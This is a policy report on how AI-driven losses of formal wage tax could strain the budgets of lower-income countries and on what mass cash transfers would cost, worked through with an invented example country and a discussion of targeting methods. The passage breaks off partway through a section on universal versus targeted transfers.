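# How lower-income countries could pay for mass cash transfers if AI shrinks the taxes on work

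## How lower-income states raise money and pay cash transfers today

A cash transfer is money that a state pays to people or households without receiving goods or services in return. Old-age grants, child benefits and monthly payments to poor families are cash transfers. Many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America run cash transfer programs and fund them mostly from general taxation.

About three quarters of United States federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). If artificial intelligence (AI) reduces the demand for human work, Korinek and Lockwood expect payroll taxes to shrink relative to the economy just as more people need support. Poorer states have less labour tax to lose, because they tax wages much less and most of their workers are outside registered employment. But they also have less of every other kind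 of revenue to fall back on.

### How much tax, and from what

The standard measure of how much tax a state collects is its tax-to-GDP ratio, which is a year's tax revenue divided by gross domestic product (GDP), the country's annual output. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, compiles these ratios for many non-member countries too and counts compulsory social security contributions as tax. The OECD's *Tax revenue trends in Asia and the Pacific* (2026) gives an average of 34.1% of GDP for OECD countries in 2024, compared with 21.7% for Latin America and the Caribbean and 19.7% for Asia and the Pacific. Africa's average was 16.1% in 2023, the latest year available.

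These are simple averages, so Tokelau counts as much as China, and the Asia-Pacific figure includes Japan and Australia. Tax revenue varies widely within each region. Bangladesh collects 6.7% of GDP. In Africa, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics in Africa 2025* (2025), Somalia collects 2.9% and Tunisia collects 34.0%, level with the average rich country. Of the 38 countries the report covers, 20 collect less than 15%.

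A state can collect a large share of GDP in tax and still have little revenue per person. Solomon Islands collected 24.0% of GDP in 2024, which came to about $600 a person after adjusting for local prices. Singapore collected only 13.4% of GDP, but that came to $20,784 a person on the same basis.

Tax-to-GDP ratios tend to move slowly. Africa's average rose by 1.4 percentage points in the ten years to 2023, but a fall of 1.2 points of GDP in non-tax revenue, which includes foreign grants and mineral royalties, cancelled most of the gain. Ratios sometimes rise faster. Brazil's went up by 2.0 points in 2024 alone, which the OECD's *Tax reforms boosted revenues in Latin America and the Caribbean in 2024* (2026) links to a major tax reform. But a finance ministry that loses revenue worth two points of GDP should not count on recovering it within a year or two. Borrowing is not an easy alternative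 either. Servicing debt cost sub-Saharan Africa $72 billion in 2023, more than double the cost a decade earlier, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends in Africa, 2013-2023* (2025).

Poorer states also tax different things. Their largest source is usually consumption, and within that, value-added tax (VAT), which businesses pay at each stage of sale, with refunds for the tax on what they buy. Most of the other taxes on goods and services are import duties and excises on products such as fuel and tobacco. The OECD's regional averages look like this:

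| Share of all tax revenue (%) | Africa, 2023 | Asia-Pacific, 2024 | Latin America and Caribbean, 2024 | OECD, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | 51.2 | 50.0 | 49.2 | 31.2 |
| of which VAT | 26.6 | 26.7 | 28.9 | 20.5 |
| Personal income tax | 16.5 | 18.2 | 9.6 | 23.7 |
| Social security contributions | 7.4 | 8.4 | 15.9 | 25.5 |
| Company income tax | 21.4 | 19.9 | 17.4 | 11.9 |

Personal income tax and social security contributions together give only a rough measure of the tax on work, because people also pay income tax on investments and on profits from their own businesses. By this measure, taxes on work supply about a quarter of tax revenue in each of the three poorer regions and about half in the OECD. The gap is wider as a share of GDP, at about 4% in Africa and 17% in the OECD. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying the average share of tax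 revenue by the average tax-to-GDP ratio.

Company tax makes up a much larger share of revenue in African states than in rich ones because their other revenue is so small. Relative to GDP, African states collect slightly less company tax, 3.3% against 3.9%. It can also come from very few payers. In Chad and Equatorial Guinea, company tax supplies more than 60% of all tax revenue, and in Chad most of that comes from oil companies. Chad's tax revenue fell from 13.1% of GDP in 2011 to 3.6% in 2016, after the oil price collapsed. The fall was unrelated to AI, but it shows how far and how fast revenue can drop when a state depends on one narrow tax base.

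### Why so few people pay income tax

The informal sector consists of workers and businesses that are not registered for tax or social insurance. It includes street traders, small farmers, most domestic workers and people who repair phones at market stalls. Official statistics instead count informal jobs. Our World in Data's *Share of workers in informal employment* (2026), using figures from the International Labour Organization (ILO), describes these as jobs without basic social or legal protection or employment benefits. A registered hotel that pays its cleaners in cash and off the books therefore has informal employees. People Matters, a trade publication, reports from an ILO study that in several countries a large share of informal employment is in formal businesses. It also reports that nearly all family members who help in a household business are informal workers.

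The UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and employment* reports that 57.8% of the world's workers had informal jobs in 2024, a share that has risen slightly since 2015. The ILO expected the number of informal workers to reach 2.1 billion by 2026, according to eTrade for all. UN News (2026) reports from the same ILO research that nearly nine in ten workers in sub-Saharan Africa are informal.

Income tax works badly in such an economy, mostly because it is hard to collect. When a bank employs a clerk, it knows the clerk's salary, deducts the tax before paying it and sends the money to the tax office. The bank also has a reason to report the salary honestly, because wages reduce its taxable profit. The tax office can collect from thousands of people by dealing with one employer. A woman who sells vegetables has no employer to do this, and her customers pay in cash and keep no receipts. To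 tax her income, an official would have to find her, estimate what she earns and collect a sum that might not cover the cost of the visit.

Governments in poor countries respond by setting the exemption threshold, the income below which nobody owes income tax, high enough to leave out most of the population. In *Employment Structure and the Rise of the Modern Tax System*, Jensen (2022) traced how that threshold moves as countries grow richer. The study combines individual-level data from 100 countries at all income levels with long historical series for the United States (1870 to 2010) and Mexico (1960 to 2010). It compares where the threshold falls in the income distribution with how many workers at each income level are employees rather than self-employed.

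As a country develops, employee jobs spread gradually from better-off workers to poorer ones, and the income tax exemption threshold moves down the income distribution with them. Jensen interprets this as evidence that the spread of employee jobs drives the growth of the income tax, because employers can report more of people's income. Further evidence in the paper supports this interpretation. On this account, poor countries have small income taxes more because few people are employees than because politicians are reluctant to tax.

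If the income tax grew because employee jobs grew, it could shrink if AI reduces those jobs. This is an inference, because Jensen's data describe expansion and nobody has yet seen a modern income tax base shrink through large-scale payroll losses. The study does establish that in a poor country the labour tax base, meaning the wages on which the state charges income tax and payroll contributions, belongs to a fairly small group of formal employees towards the top of the income distribution. Many of them work in offices, where much of the work is the kind AI can do.

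To bring more people and small businesses into the tax system, some governments have run registration drives or cut tax rates. Others use presumptive taxes, which charge a business on something easy to observe, such as its turnover, instead of its actual profit. The OECD's *Revenue Statistics in Asia and the Pacific 2026* (2026) finds that the results have been mixed. It advises governments to focus less on who is formal and more on the taxpayers who could contribute the most revenue. For example, an inspector's week is better spent on a self-employed surgeon who declares very little income than on a hundred vegetable sellers.

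Consumption taxes avoid part of this problem. The state can collect VAT at the port and from large wholesalers, and an unregistered shopkeeper who buys from them pays the tax as part of the price and cannot claim it back. So informal workers do pay tax, although how heavily it falls on the poor is disputed.

### Kinds of cash transfer

Rich countries deliver much of their support through social insurance. Workers and their employers pay contributions, and the workers later draw a pension or an unemployment benefit. People who have never been on a payroll usually can't claim these benefits.

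Some lower-income countries have copied this model, while others make little use of it. Morocco and Tunisia, which followed the French system, finance a wide range of benefits from contributions. In South Africa, the OECD notes, contributions finance only the Unemployment Insurance Fund, and general revenue pays for social assistance in old age, sickness and maternity. If formal wages fell, Tunisia's benefits would lose their dedicated source of money, while South Africa would have to pay for its grants from a smaller general budget that also funds schools and hospitals.

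Transfers from general revenue come in several forms. A universal basic income is a regular cash transfer to every person, regardless of income or work, and is the most expensive form. Targeting limits a transfer to a chosen group, such as the poorest 40% of people. This costs less, but the state must identify those people, few of whom have payslips in lower-income countries. A conditional transfer comes with a requirement, typically that the family's children attend school or have regular health checks. A social pension goes to people above a certain age, whether or not they ever paid contributions. Schemes often combine these features. Most conditional transfers are targeted, and a social pension may go to all old people or only to poor ones.

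A government can pay people it cannot tax. To send money to a vegetable seller, it needs to know who she is and have a way to reach her, such as a bank account, a mobile phone or a post office. It doesn't need to know what she earns unless the transfer is targeted. Informality therefore limits a government's ability to raise money for a mass transfer far more than its ability to pay it out.

### Rents and borders

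If AI moves income from wages to profits, profits are the obvious thing to tax. How well that can work depends on two distinctions from public finance.

Ordinary profit differs from economic rent, which is profit above what was needed to make the investment worthwhile. Suppose investors will put $100 million into a business only if they expect to earn $10 million a year, and the business earns $25 million. The rent is $15 million. A government could tax much of that and the investment would still have been worth making, whereas a tax that cut into the first $10 million might have stopped it. Korinek and Lockwood name land, radio spectrum, datasets that nobody can replicate and monopoly profits in AI as possible sources of rent, but they concede that rent is hard to tell from a normal return in practice.

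Taxes also differ in which country gets to charge them. A source-based tax is charged by the country where income arises or where people use a service. A residence-based tax is charged by the country where the owner lives or the company is based. When a Californian AI company sells subscriptions to firms in Nairobi, a Kenyan tax on those sales is source-based and an American tax on the company's worldwide profit is residence-based. A country can generally charge ordinary company tax only if the company has a local branch or subsidiary. Digital firms can operate without one, and the OECD says that African countries have lost significant revenue as a result.

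Advice written for the United States may therefore not suit Nigeria or Bangladesh. In *When the rules break*, an opinion piece from the consultancy Africa Practice, 'Amaka Yvonne Onyemenam argues that a country with its own AI industry has to avoid taxing it so heavily that it fails, while African governments have to find a way to get a share of the gains booked by foreign firms, which build most of the models and own most of the computing equipment. The piece is advocacy and offers no revenue estimates, but its description of who owns the models and equipment is a fair starting point for most lower-income states.

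### An invented country for the sums

This report uses one invented country, with round numbers, to test every option. The country has 100 million people and a GDP of $300 billion, or $3,000 a person, and it collects 15% of GDP in tax.

| Revenue | % of GDP | $ billion a year | $ a person | Share of all tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption taxes | 7.0 | 21.0 | 210 | 47% |
| Income tax and payroll contributions | 3.5 | 10.5 | 105 | 23% |
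| Company tax | 3.0 | 9.0 | 90 | 20% |
| Other taxes | 1.5 | 4.5 | 45 | 10% |
| Total | 15.0 | 45.0 | 450 | 100% |

The tax mix is close to the African average. Formal wages are 20% of GDP, or $60 billion, and the state collects 17.5 cents of each dollar of wages in income tax and contributions. Consumption is 70% of GDP, or $210 billion, and the state collects 10 cents of each dollar spent in consumption taxes. One per cent of GDP is $3 billion, enough to give every inhabitant $30 a year before administrative costs.

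These calculations hold GDP constant, so when wages fall by $3 billion, some other income, most likely profit, rises by $3 billion. This simplification separates the effect of a change in who earns the income from guesses about how much income there will be, and is not a forecast. Faster growth would reduce the losses, and a large bill for imported AI services could increase them.

Income tax and payroll contributions depend directly on formal wages. Consumption taxes depend on them indirectly, since people spend what they earn, although much of the $210 billion of spending comes from informal earnings and other income. Company tax could rise or fall, depending on whether the extra profit ends up where the state can tax it. The country's finance ministry therefore has to find out how much of its $45 billion depends on wages and what could replace that part.

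## Estimating how much revenue AI puts at risk

Nobody knows how many jobs AI will replace in lower-income countries. But a finance ministry can work out how much revenue it would lose with each job, because that depends on tax rates and spending habits it can observe today. It can then see how much the total loss changes under different forecasts of job losses.

### From lost wages to lost revenue

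The estimate takes five steps.

1. Add up the formal wages in occupations that AI could take over, using payroll tax returns or a labour force survey.
2. Estimate how much of that pay will disappear, allowing for slow adoption and for people who find other formal jobs.
3. Multiply the lost pay by the effective rate of income tax and payroll contributions.
4. Work out how much less the workers will spend, and multiply that by the effective rate of consumption tax.
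5. Estimate how much of the lost pay will turn into profit that the country can tax, and subtract the tax on it.

Suppose the example country loses formal wages worth 2% of GDP, which is $6 billion, or a tenth of all formal pay. With wage taxes of 17.5 cents on the dollar, the state loses revenue worth 0.35% of GDP. Workers lose the other 1.65% in take-home pay. If they would have spent 80% of that, spending falls by 1.32% of GDP, and with consumption taxes of 10 cents on the dollar, the state loses another 0.13%. The state's total loss is 0.48% of GDP, or about $1.4 billion.

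Employers no longer pay those wages, so their profits may rise. If all $6 billion becomes profit inside the country and the state collects 15% of it, company tax brings in an extra 0.30% of GDP and the loss shrinks to 0.18% of GDP.

| % of GDP | Wages worth 2% of GDP disappear | Wages worth 10% of GDP disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Wage taxes lost | 0.35 | 1.75 |
| Consumption taxes lost | 0.13 | 0.66 |
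| Loss if the country can tax none of the profit | 0.48 | 2.41 |
| Company tax gained if it can tax all of the profit | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| Loss after that company tax | 0.18 | 0.91 |

The right-hand column shows the case where half of all formal pay disappears. The state would lose revenue worth 2.41% of GDP, or $7.2 billion, which is about a sixth of everything it collects.

On these figures, each dollar of formal pay that disappears costs the state 24.1 cents, or 9.1 cents if the whole dollar becomes profit that the state can tax. Most real cases will fall in between. Suppose a bank cuts $100 million from its wage bill, pays $20 million of the saving to an AI supplier in California and keeps $80 million as extra profit. The state used to collect $24.1 million from those wages, including tax on what the clerks bought with them. It now collects $12 million from the bank's extra profit and, under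 ordinary company tax rules, nothing from the supplier.

A ministry should replace the assumptions with its own figures, because some of them affect the estimates considerably. The 17.5% rate is an average over all formal employees, and income tax usually takes a larger share of high salaries. If the lost pay were taxed at 25%, the first loss in the table would be 0.62% of GDP instead of 0.48%. However, company owners who live in the country will spend part of their extra profit and pay consumption tax on what they spend. If they spent 40% of what was left after company tax, the 0.18% would fall to about 0.11%.

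Workers who lose formal jobs may also start trading informally. If this replaces half their take-home pay, the state loses half as much consumption tax but still loses all the wage taxes. If they take customers from people already selling on the same street, those people will spend less, so the state recovers nothing.

### How far wage taxes could rise

A government might respond by taxing the remaining wages more heavily. If formal wages in the example country fell from 20% of GDP to 10%, the government would have to raise its tax rate on them from 17.5% to 35% to keep collecting 3.5% of GDP.

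There is a limit to how much any rate can raise, and Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive a formula for it:

maximum labour-tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of output that goes to owners of capital, so 1 − α is the share that goes to workers. The elasticity of labour supply is ε. If ε is 0.5, a 1% cut in take-home pay per hour leads people to work about 0.5% less.

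The proof is in their appendix. Labour-tax revenue is the tax rate, τ, times workers' share of output. But a higher rate makes people work less, so output is proportional to (1 − τ) raised to the power ε(1 − α). Revenue therefore peaks at τ = 1 ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α)). Multiplying that rate by workers' share of output gives the formula.

If ε is 0.5 and capital's share is 40%, labour taxes can raise at most 0.6 ÷ 1.3, or 46% of GDP, at a tax rate of 77%. If AI pushes capital's share up to 70%, the maximum falls to 0.3 ÷ 1.15, or 26% of GDP, even though the revenue-maximising rate rises to 87%. As capital's share approaches 100%, the maximum falls towards zero. Labour's share of GDP shrinks in these examples, but Korinek and Lockwood note that labour earnings could still rise in dollars if AI makes output grow fast enough.

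No government taxes work at close to 77%. The formula also treats all labour as taxable, so it needs adapting before it is much use for a poor country. A rough fix is to replace workers' whole share of output with formal wages. The maximum for the example country is then 18% of GDP today and 9.5% if formal wages halve. The state collects 3.5%, so by this measure it could collect much more.

Governments have less room to raise wage taxes in practice than the formula suggests, because the model assumes people can avoid the tax only by working less. In reality, a clerk can also agree with the employer to take half the salary in cash, off the books, and work the same hours. In a country where most people already work informally, a 35% rate would push many more to do the same. Higher wage taxes are therefore an unpromising way to make up for a shrinking labour tax base.

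### How many taxable jobs AI could replace

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives the widest estimate of jobs at risk in poorer countries. It estimates that generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text, images or computer code) could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones. In a further 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, the technology could make workers more productive without replacing them. The equivalent figure for high-income countries is 18.7%, according to the World Bank's announcement of the report (World Bank, 2026).

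The underlying scores come from one of the report's background papers, *Disruption without Dividend?*, by International Labour Organization and World Bank researchers Pawel Gmyrek, Mariana Viollaz and Hernan Winkler. In studies of this kind, experts or language models rate how well AI could do each of an occupation's tasks, and researchers combine the ratings into an exposure score for the occupation. They then count how many people work in each occupation. The World Bank's chart of the results covers 137 countries. A high score means that AI would more likely replace the worker than help, and a medium score means the reverse.

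According to the report's foreword, however, AI could automate less than a tenth of jobs in developing economies and more than a third in high-income ones. The first figure is loosely consistent with 4.5%, but the second is far above 14.2%. The second figure may include every exposed job in rich countries, even those where AI would only help, since 14.2% and 18.7% add up to 32.9%. That is a guess, and 32.9% is still slightly less than a third. The 4.5% and 14.2% figures are safer to use because they refer clearly to automation and appear in both the main text and the announcement.

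Losing 4.5% of all jobs would still be more than a small threat to revenue, because the jobs that AI can automate are largely formal office jobs. Suppose a fifth of workers in the example country are formal employees and hold all the automatable jobs. Then 4.5% of all jobs is 22.5% of formal jobs. At average formal pay, those jobs carry wages worth 4.5% of GDP. Losing all of them would cost the state 1.08% of GDP, or 0.41% if it could tax all the resulting profit.

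By this calculation, the table's 2% case is plausible with today's technology, because the country would lose wages worth 2% of GDP if it lost a little under half of the jobs that AI could already automate. The 10% case would require AI to spread into much more of the formal economy. The country would have to lose all the jobs that AI could already automate and many more, including a lot in which the World Bank expects AI to help the worker.

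### Who uses AI, and what has happened to hiring

Exposure scores measure what AI could do, but actual use lags far behind in poor countries. Nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025, compared with 0.7% in low-income ones. According to the World Bank, that is a 36-fold difference, although exposure is only three times as high in high-income countries. Firms in poorer countries also use AI for simpler tasks. In a survey of formal businesses in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, an average of 10% used AI agents or automated workflows, compared with 24% in the United States.

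In poor countries, the people who use AI are often the ones who pay income tax. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) examined five rounds of usage data from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, covering January 2025 to February 2026. Their index of how concentrated the value of AI use is across occupations averages 0.4 to 0.5 in high-income countries. It is close to 1.0 in developing countries, where a small group of professionals accounts for nearly all the value. They also valued the working time that AI saves worldwide at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP.

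Those professionals won't necessarily lose their jobs soon, and a lawyer who drafts contracts twice as fast may earn more and pay more tax. The data also come from one company's products, and people may use ChatGPT differently. But if AI starts to replace the work it now speeds up, the first workers affected will probably be a group whose taxes the government depends on.

Evidence of actual job losses is still thin. In a background paper for the World Bank's report, Huang and colleagues studied online job advertisements in 84 economies between 2021 and 2025. After the release of ChatGPT, advertisements for jobs that AI can easily replace fell in high-income countries. The effect in low- and middle-income countries was much smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero. But in South Asia, monthly listings fell by about 20% in the white-collar occupations that AI most easily replaces.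 In China, the losses fell disproportionately on entry-level jobs, well-paid positions and highly educated workers. Online advertisements represent big-city employers better than small firms, so they are a poor guide to the whole labour market but a more useful one to the formal jobs that matter for tax.

A drop in hiring reduces tax revenue slowly. A company that stops recruiting graduates still has its older staff, who earn more, pay more tax and leave over many years. By the time wage tax receipts visibly fall, the state may have lost several years of new taxpayers. Ministries could track the number of people who appear on a payroll for the first time, which would fall well before total receipts.

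AI could also cause tax revenue to fall short of long-term plans. In Kenya, information technology, finance and professional services provided only 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank. A country that expects similar growth is counting on taxes from jobs that don't exist yet. If the example country had planned for formal wages to grow from 20% to 24% of GDP and they stayed at 20%, its consumption and wage taxes would fall short of the plan by almost 1% of GDP. A method that counts only existing jobs would miss this shortfall because nobody would have lost a job.

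### Work sold to customers abroad

Call centres, back-office processing and software services need a separate estimate. The state can tax at least some of what a bank in the example country saves by automating its own call centre. But when an American bank automates work that it used to buy from the example country, the saving goes to the American bank, and the example country loses both the wages and the exporter's profit.

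Suppose that outsourcing firms earn $5 billion a year from foreign clients, pay $4 billion of it in wages and keep $1 billion as profit, and then lose half of their contracts. The $2 billion in lost wages costs the state $482 million in wage and consumption taxes, and the $500 million in lost profit costs it $75 million in company tax. The total is $557 million, or 0.19% of GDP. If domestic employers had automated the same amount of work and kept all the savings as taxable profit, the state would have lost $182 million. The usual assumption that GDP stays constant doesn't hold for the outsourcing firms, because the lost income has left the country. If these firms had a tax holiday and paid no company tax, the state would lose only the $482 million in wage and consumption taxes.

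Outsourcing is a large enough industry in some countries for this to matter. In the Philippines, it employs about 1.3 million people. The World Bank also names Egypt, Jordan and Morocco as countries that have set themselves up as regional exporters of services and already have few formal jobs for educated young people.

It is less clear whether AI is shrinking the trade. One large online freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, with the steepest falls in occupations that AI can easily replace. But platform freelancers do short, separate jobs that clients can quickly move to a chatbot, whereas a bank with a five-year call centre contract can't switch as fast. Some studies find that AI increases outsourcing by making foreign workers more productive, and others find no measurable effect.

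Data on 196,202 South Asian firms suggest an early, modest decline in job advertisements. After ChatGPT came out, firms whose work was more exposed to AI cut their advertisements by 1.6% relative to less exposed firms. The World Bank compared firms about half the exposure ranking apart, so the 1.6% reflects an ordinary difference in exposure, whereas the 20% fall in listings covers only the most replaceable occupations. The decline was larger at subsidiaries of multinationals and at firms with foreign customers than at purely local firms. Multinationals can move work between countries, or automate it, more easily than local firms can.

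The government of a country with a big outsourcing sector can track AI's effect on that sector's jobs and taxes more closely than researchers can, because a few hundred employers usually file payroll returns for most of the industry. It could use those employers' monthly headcount, starting salaries and wage tax to see whether contracts are disappearing and to separate that loss from AI's effects on the rest of the economy.

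### What larger job losses would do

None of this evidence covers a world in which AI can do most work. In December 2025, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) held an exercise to explore such a world. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise, in which about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts worked in small groups on two scenarios. In both, AI can do a wide range of mental and manual tasks by the early 2030s. In the baseline, regulation, weak infrastructure and public resistance slow its spread. In the "runaway" scenario, it spreads quickly, with few obstacles. The groups first discussed what would happen over five years if governments changed nothing, and then what governments could do.

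Participants expected revenue from wage taxes to fall in both scenarios, and faster in the runaway one. They thought higher company taxes would replace only part of the lost revenue, because capital moves across borders and countries compete to attract it. Barhoumi and colleagues say the problem is worst in countries that mainly consume AI services rather than produce them, which include most lower-income countries.

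The exercise was a structured discussion that produced a list of pressures but no estimate that a ministry could put in a budget. Its participants assumed that AI would become very capable, so the exercise is useful for asking what would happen to revenue in that case, but not for judging how likely that case is.

*When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, a Windfall Trust paper by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, simulates an average OECD country in six scenarios. The Trust works on how to share AI's economic gains. In the most favourable scenario, total tax revenue over ten years is roughly flat. In the least favourable, it falls by up to 15%, and the damage to public finances reaches 28% once support for displaced workers is included.

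The model's revenue losses come through three channels. Income moves from wages to profits, which OECD countries tax less. Some of the profit goes to companies based abroad. Some of the gain reaches consumers as lower prices or free services, which produce no profit to tax. The example country's calculation leaves out this last channel. If competition forced the bank with the automated clerks to pass on all its savings as lower fees, it would have no extra profit and the state would collect no extra company tax.

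A ten-year total also doesn't show when the losses occur. If the shortfall grows by the same amount each year, the last year's shortfall is nearly twice the ten-year average, so a 15% loss over the decade could mean a loss of more than a quarter of revenue in the final year.

These percentages don't apply directly to lower-income countries. If taxes on work fell by a tenth, the average OECD country would lose about 5% of its revenue, while the example country would lose only 2.3%. But the example country would find the other two channels harder to deal with. It is less likely to host the companies that earn the profits, and it starts with far less revenue per person, so even a smaller percentage loss could force it to close clinics.

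The three warnings are also less independent than they look. Korinek helped to organise the IMF workshop, and Windfall Trust staff helped to design and run the workshop's scenario exercise. The warnings could still be right, but a ministry shouldn't count them as three separate confirmations.

### Why the World Bank sounds more cheerful than the IMF

The World Bank says poorer countries have more to gain from AI than to fear, but Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the IMF, warns in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026) that AI could reduce labour income and "erode the tax base". She advises governments to review their medium-term budget plans.

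Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Georgieva cites an estimate that about 40% of the world's jobs are exposed to AI, far more than 4.5%, but the 40% includes jobs that AI would improve and covers rich countries, where exposure reaches about 60%. The two institutions mostly agree on what has happened so far. Georgieva sees no apparent effect on overall employment, while IMF research on Asia and the Pacific finds that employers' demand for workers in highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 10%.

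The World Bank also has some direct evidence for its optimism. Few of the firms it surveyed expected AI to reduce their workforce over the next three years. That is mildly reassuring, although the firms were predicting their own behaviour and most had only begun to use AI.

Its stronger argument is about growth. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in developing economies from 4.1% to 4.9% a year during the 2020s. If the example country got the same boost for ten years, its GDP would be about 8% larger than without it. The country could then collect the same revenue even if its tax-to-GDP ratio fell from 15% to 13.9%. The extra growth would be just enough to cover the loss of every job in the 4.5%, even if the state could tax none of the profit. But if half of formal wages disappeared, the ratio would fall to 12.6%, and revenue would be about 9% lower than without AI,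 despite the extra growth.

So the World Bank's optimism is reasonable for revenue if job losses stay within its own estimates and growth is strong, but growth could fall short. The World Bank expects that, at current rates of AI adoption, developing economies will get less than half the productivity gain of advanced ones. Slow adoption protects formal jobs at home but limits the growth that would offset any losses. It also does little to protect outsourcing workers, because their foreign clients decide how fast to automate.

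### If AI improves quickly or reaches manual work

Exposure scores can become outdated, as the World Bank acknowledges, because they rate AI against fixed descriptions of today's tasks while both the technology and the jobs keep changing. AI has already moved from chatbots to agents that carry out a series of tasks without supervision. A job in which AI can do only some of the tasks may get a medium score, which suggests that AI will help the worker. But if AI becomes able to do the remaining tasks, the employer may no longer need the worker. If that happened to a quarter of the medium-exposure jobs in low- and middle-income countries, the share of all jobs there that AI could automate would almost double, from 4.5% to 8.6%.

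The scores can also overstate the losses, because they leave out new occupations and ignore power cuts, poor data and customers who insist on talking to a person. A ministry is better off estimating the revenue at risk for several possible shares of wages lost than relying on any single score.

Robots would expose more jobs to AI. The World Bank models a moderate scenario in which 2.5% of the occupations not yet exposed become exposed each year. By 2035, AI could then replace or assist workers in about 25% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries. In the advanced scenario, the rate is 10% a year, AI reaches routine manual work in factories and on farms, and more than 50% of jobs become exposed.

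The loss of revenue would not grow in proportion to lost earnings, because most farm labourers and many other manual workers pay no income tax. When an informal worker in the example country loses a dollar of earnings, the state loses at most about 8 cents, all of it consumption tax, compared with 24.1 cents for a formal worker. Factories are an exception, because many garment and electronics workers have formal jobs that exist only while their wages are low, and cheap, capable robots would let foreign buyers bring that production home. The revenue loss would then be similar to that from a lost call centre contract, with no domestic profit to make up for the lost wages.

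For most other manual work, cash transfers would cost the government more than the lost tax. If machines replaced a million informal labourers who each earned $1,000 a year, the example country would lose about $80 million in tax. Cash transfers covering even half of their lost earnings would cost $500 million.

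## Choosing who is paid and working out the cost

A finance ministry can work out the cost of a cash transfer from the size of the payment and the number of people who get it:

cost ÷ GDP = (yearly benefit per person ÷ GDP per person) × share of people paid

In the example country, $10 a month is $120 a year, or 4% of GDP per person. Paying everyone therefore costs 4% of GDP, and paying fewer people costs proportionally less.

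| Who gets $10 a month | People (millions) | Cost ($ billion a year) | Cost (% of GDP) | Cost as a share of current tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 27% |
| Adults | 60 | 7.2 | 2.4 | 16% |
| Children | 40 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 11% |
| The poorest 40% of people | 40 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 11% |

Even a small universal payment would strain the budget more than the lost taxes would. If employers automated every job that AI can already do, the state would lose revenue worth at most 1.08% of GDP. Paying everyone $10 a month would cost nearly four times as much. If local prices are two-fifths of American ones, $10 a month buys about as much as 80 cents a day would in the United States, well below the World Bank's current extreme poverty line of $3 a day.

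The cost as a share of GDP falls if GDP per person grows faster than the benefit. Suppose GDP per person grows by 3% a year after inflation and the government raises the benefit only in line with prices. After ten years, the universal payment would cost 3% of GDP instead of 4%, but people who depend on it would fall further behind everyone else.

Paying every child costs the same as paying the poorest 40% of people. It is much easier to administer, because a birth certificate proves a child's age, while no equivalent document proves that someone is poor.

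### Finding poor people without income records

Governments in at least fifty low- and middle-income countries choose recipients with a proxy means test, a formula that predicts a household's living standard from things an official can see, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). Hanna and Olken (2018) explain how it works in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*. A survey first records what a sample of households consume and own. Nobody's benefits depend on the answers, so people have little reason to lie. Statisticians then calculate how well each visible item, such as a fridge or a dirt floor, predicts consumption. Enumerators go door to door, often to millions of homes, and record only those items. The government pays the households whose predicted consumption is below a cut-off.

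The predictions are rough. In Indonesia and Peru, Hanna and Olken's formulas explained between 53% and 66% of the variation in household consumption. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) reports weaker results for nine African countries, from 12% in Ethiopia to 50% in Burkina Faso. Machine learning hardly helped, and in five of the nine countries it did slightly worse than the standard statistical method.

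A government choosing which households to pay can leave out some that are poor (exclusion errors) and pay some that aren't (inclusion errors). Raising the cut-off reduces exclusion errors but increases inclusion errors. To reach 80% of the intended households in Indonesia and Peru, their governments would also have to pay between 22% and 31% of the households they did not intend to pay.

These errors raise the cost. If the example country reached 80% of its poorest 40%, it would pay 32 million poor people and miss 8 million. At the same error rates, it would also pay 13 to 19 million people outside that group. The transfers would cost 1.8% to 2.0% of GDP instead of 1.6%.

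Governments can also let communities choose who is paid. Each village gets a fixed number of places and holds a meeting to decide who needs them most. Hanna and Olken tested this with colleagues in Indonesia. The meetings were only slightly worse than the formula at finding households with low consumption, and better at finding those who considered themselves poor. Villagers strongly preferred the meetings, and the researchers found no sign that local leaders captured the benefits. But villagers can't tell whether their own poor are poorer than those of the next district, so the government still has to decide how many places each village gets.

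A cheaper method is to pay people according to where they live. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) compares targeting methods using household surveys from 34 countries. If a government knows only each household's region and whether it is urban or rural, cutting extreme poverty to 1% of the population costs 45% more than if it also has detailed household data. In Togo, targeting with satellite images alone raised the cost by 18%. Phone records could also help identify poorer people, because better-off people tend to buy more airtime, but the records miss anyone without a phone.

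### The case for paying everyone

Hanna and Olken used the Indonesian and Peruvian surveys to ask whether such an error-prone system is still better than paying everyone. They had data on 263,705 households in Indonesia and 46,305 in Peru. They fitted each country's formula, which used 82 variables in Indonesia and 72 in Peru, to half the households and tested it on the other half. They then took a fixed budget for each country, modelled on a real transfer programme ($1.83 billion a year in Indonesia and $274 million in Peru), and moved the cut-off to divide it among more or fewer households.

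To compare the results, they needed to say how much more a dollar is worth to a poor person. Their main calculation adds up this measure of well-being across households:

(income + benefit)^(1 − ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ), with ρ = 3

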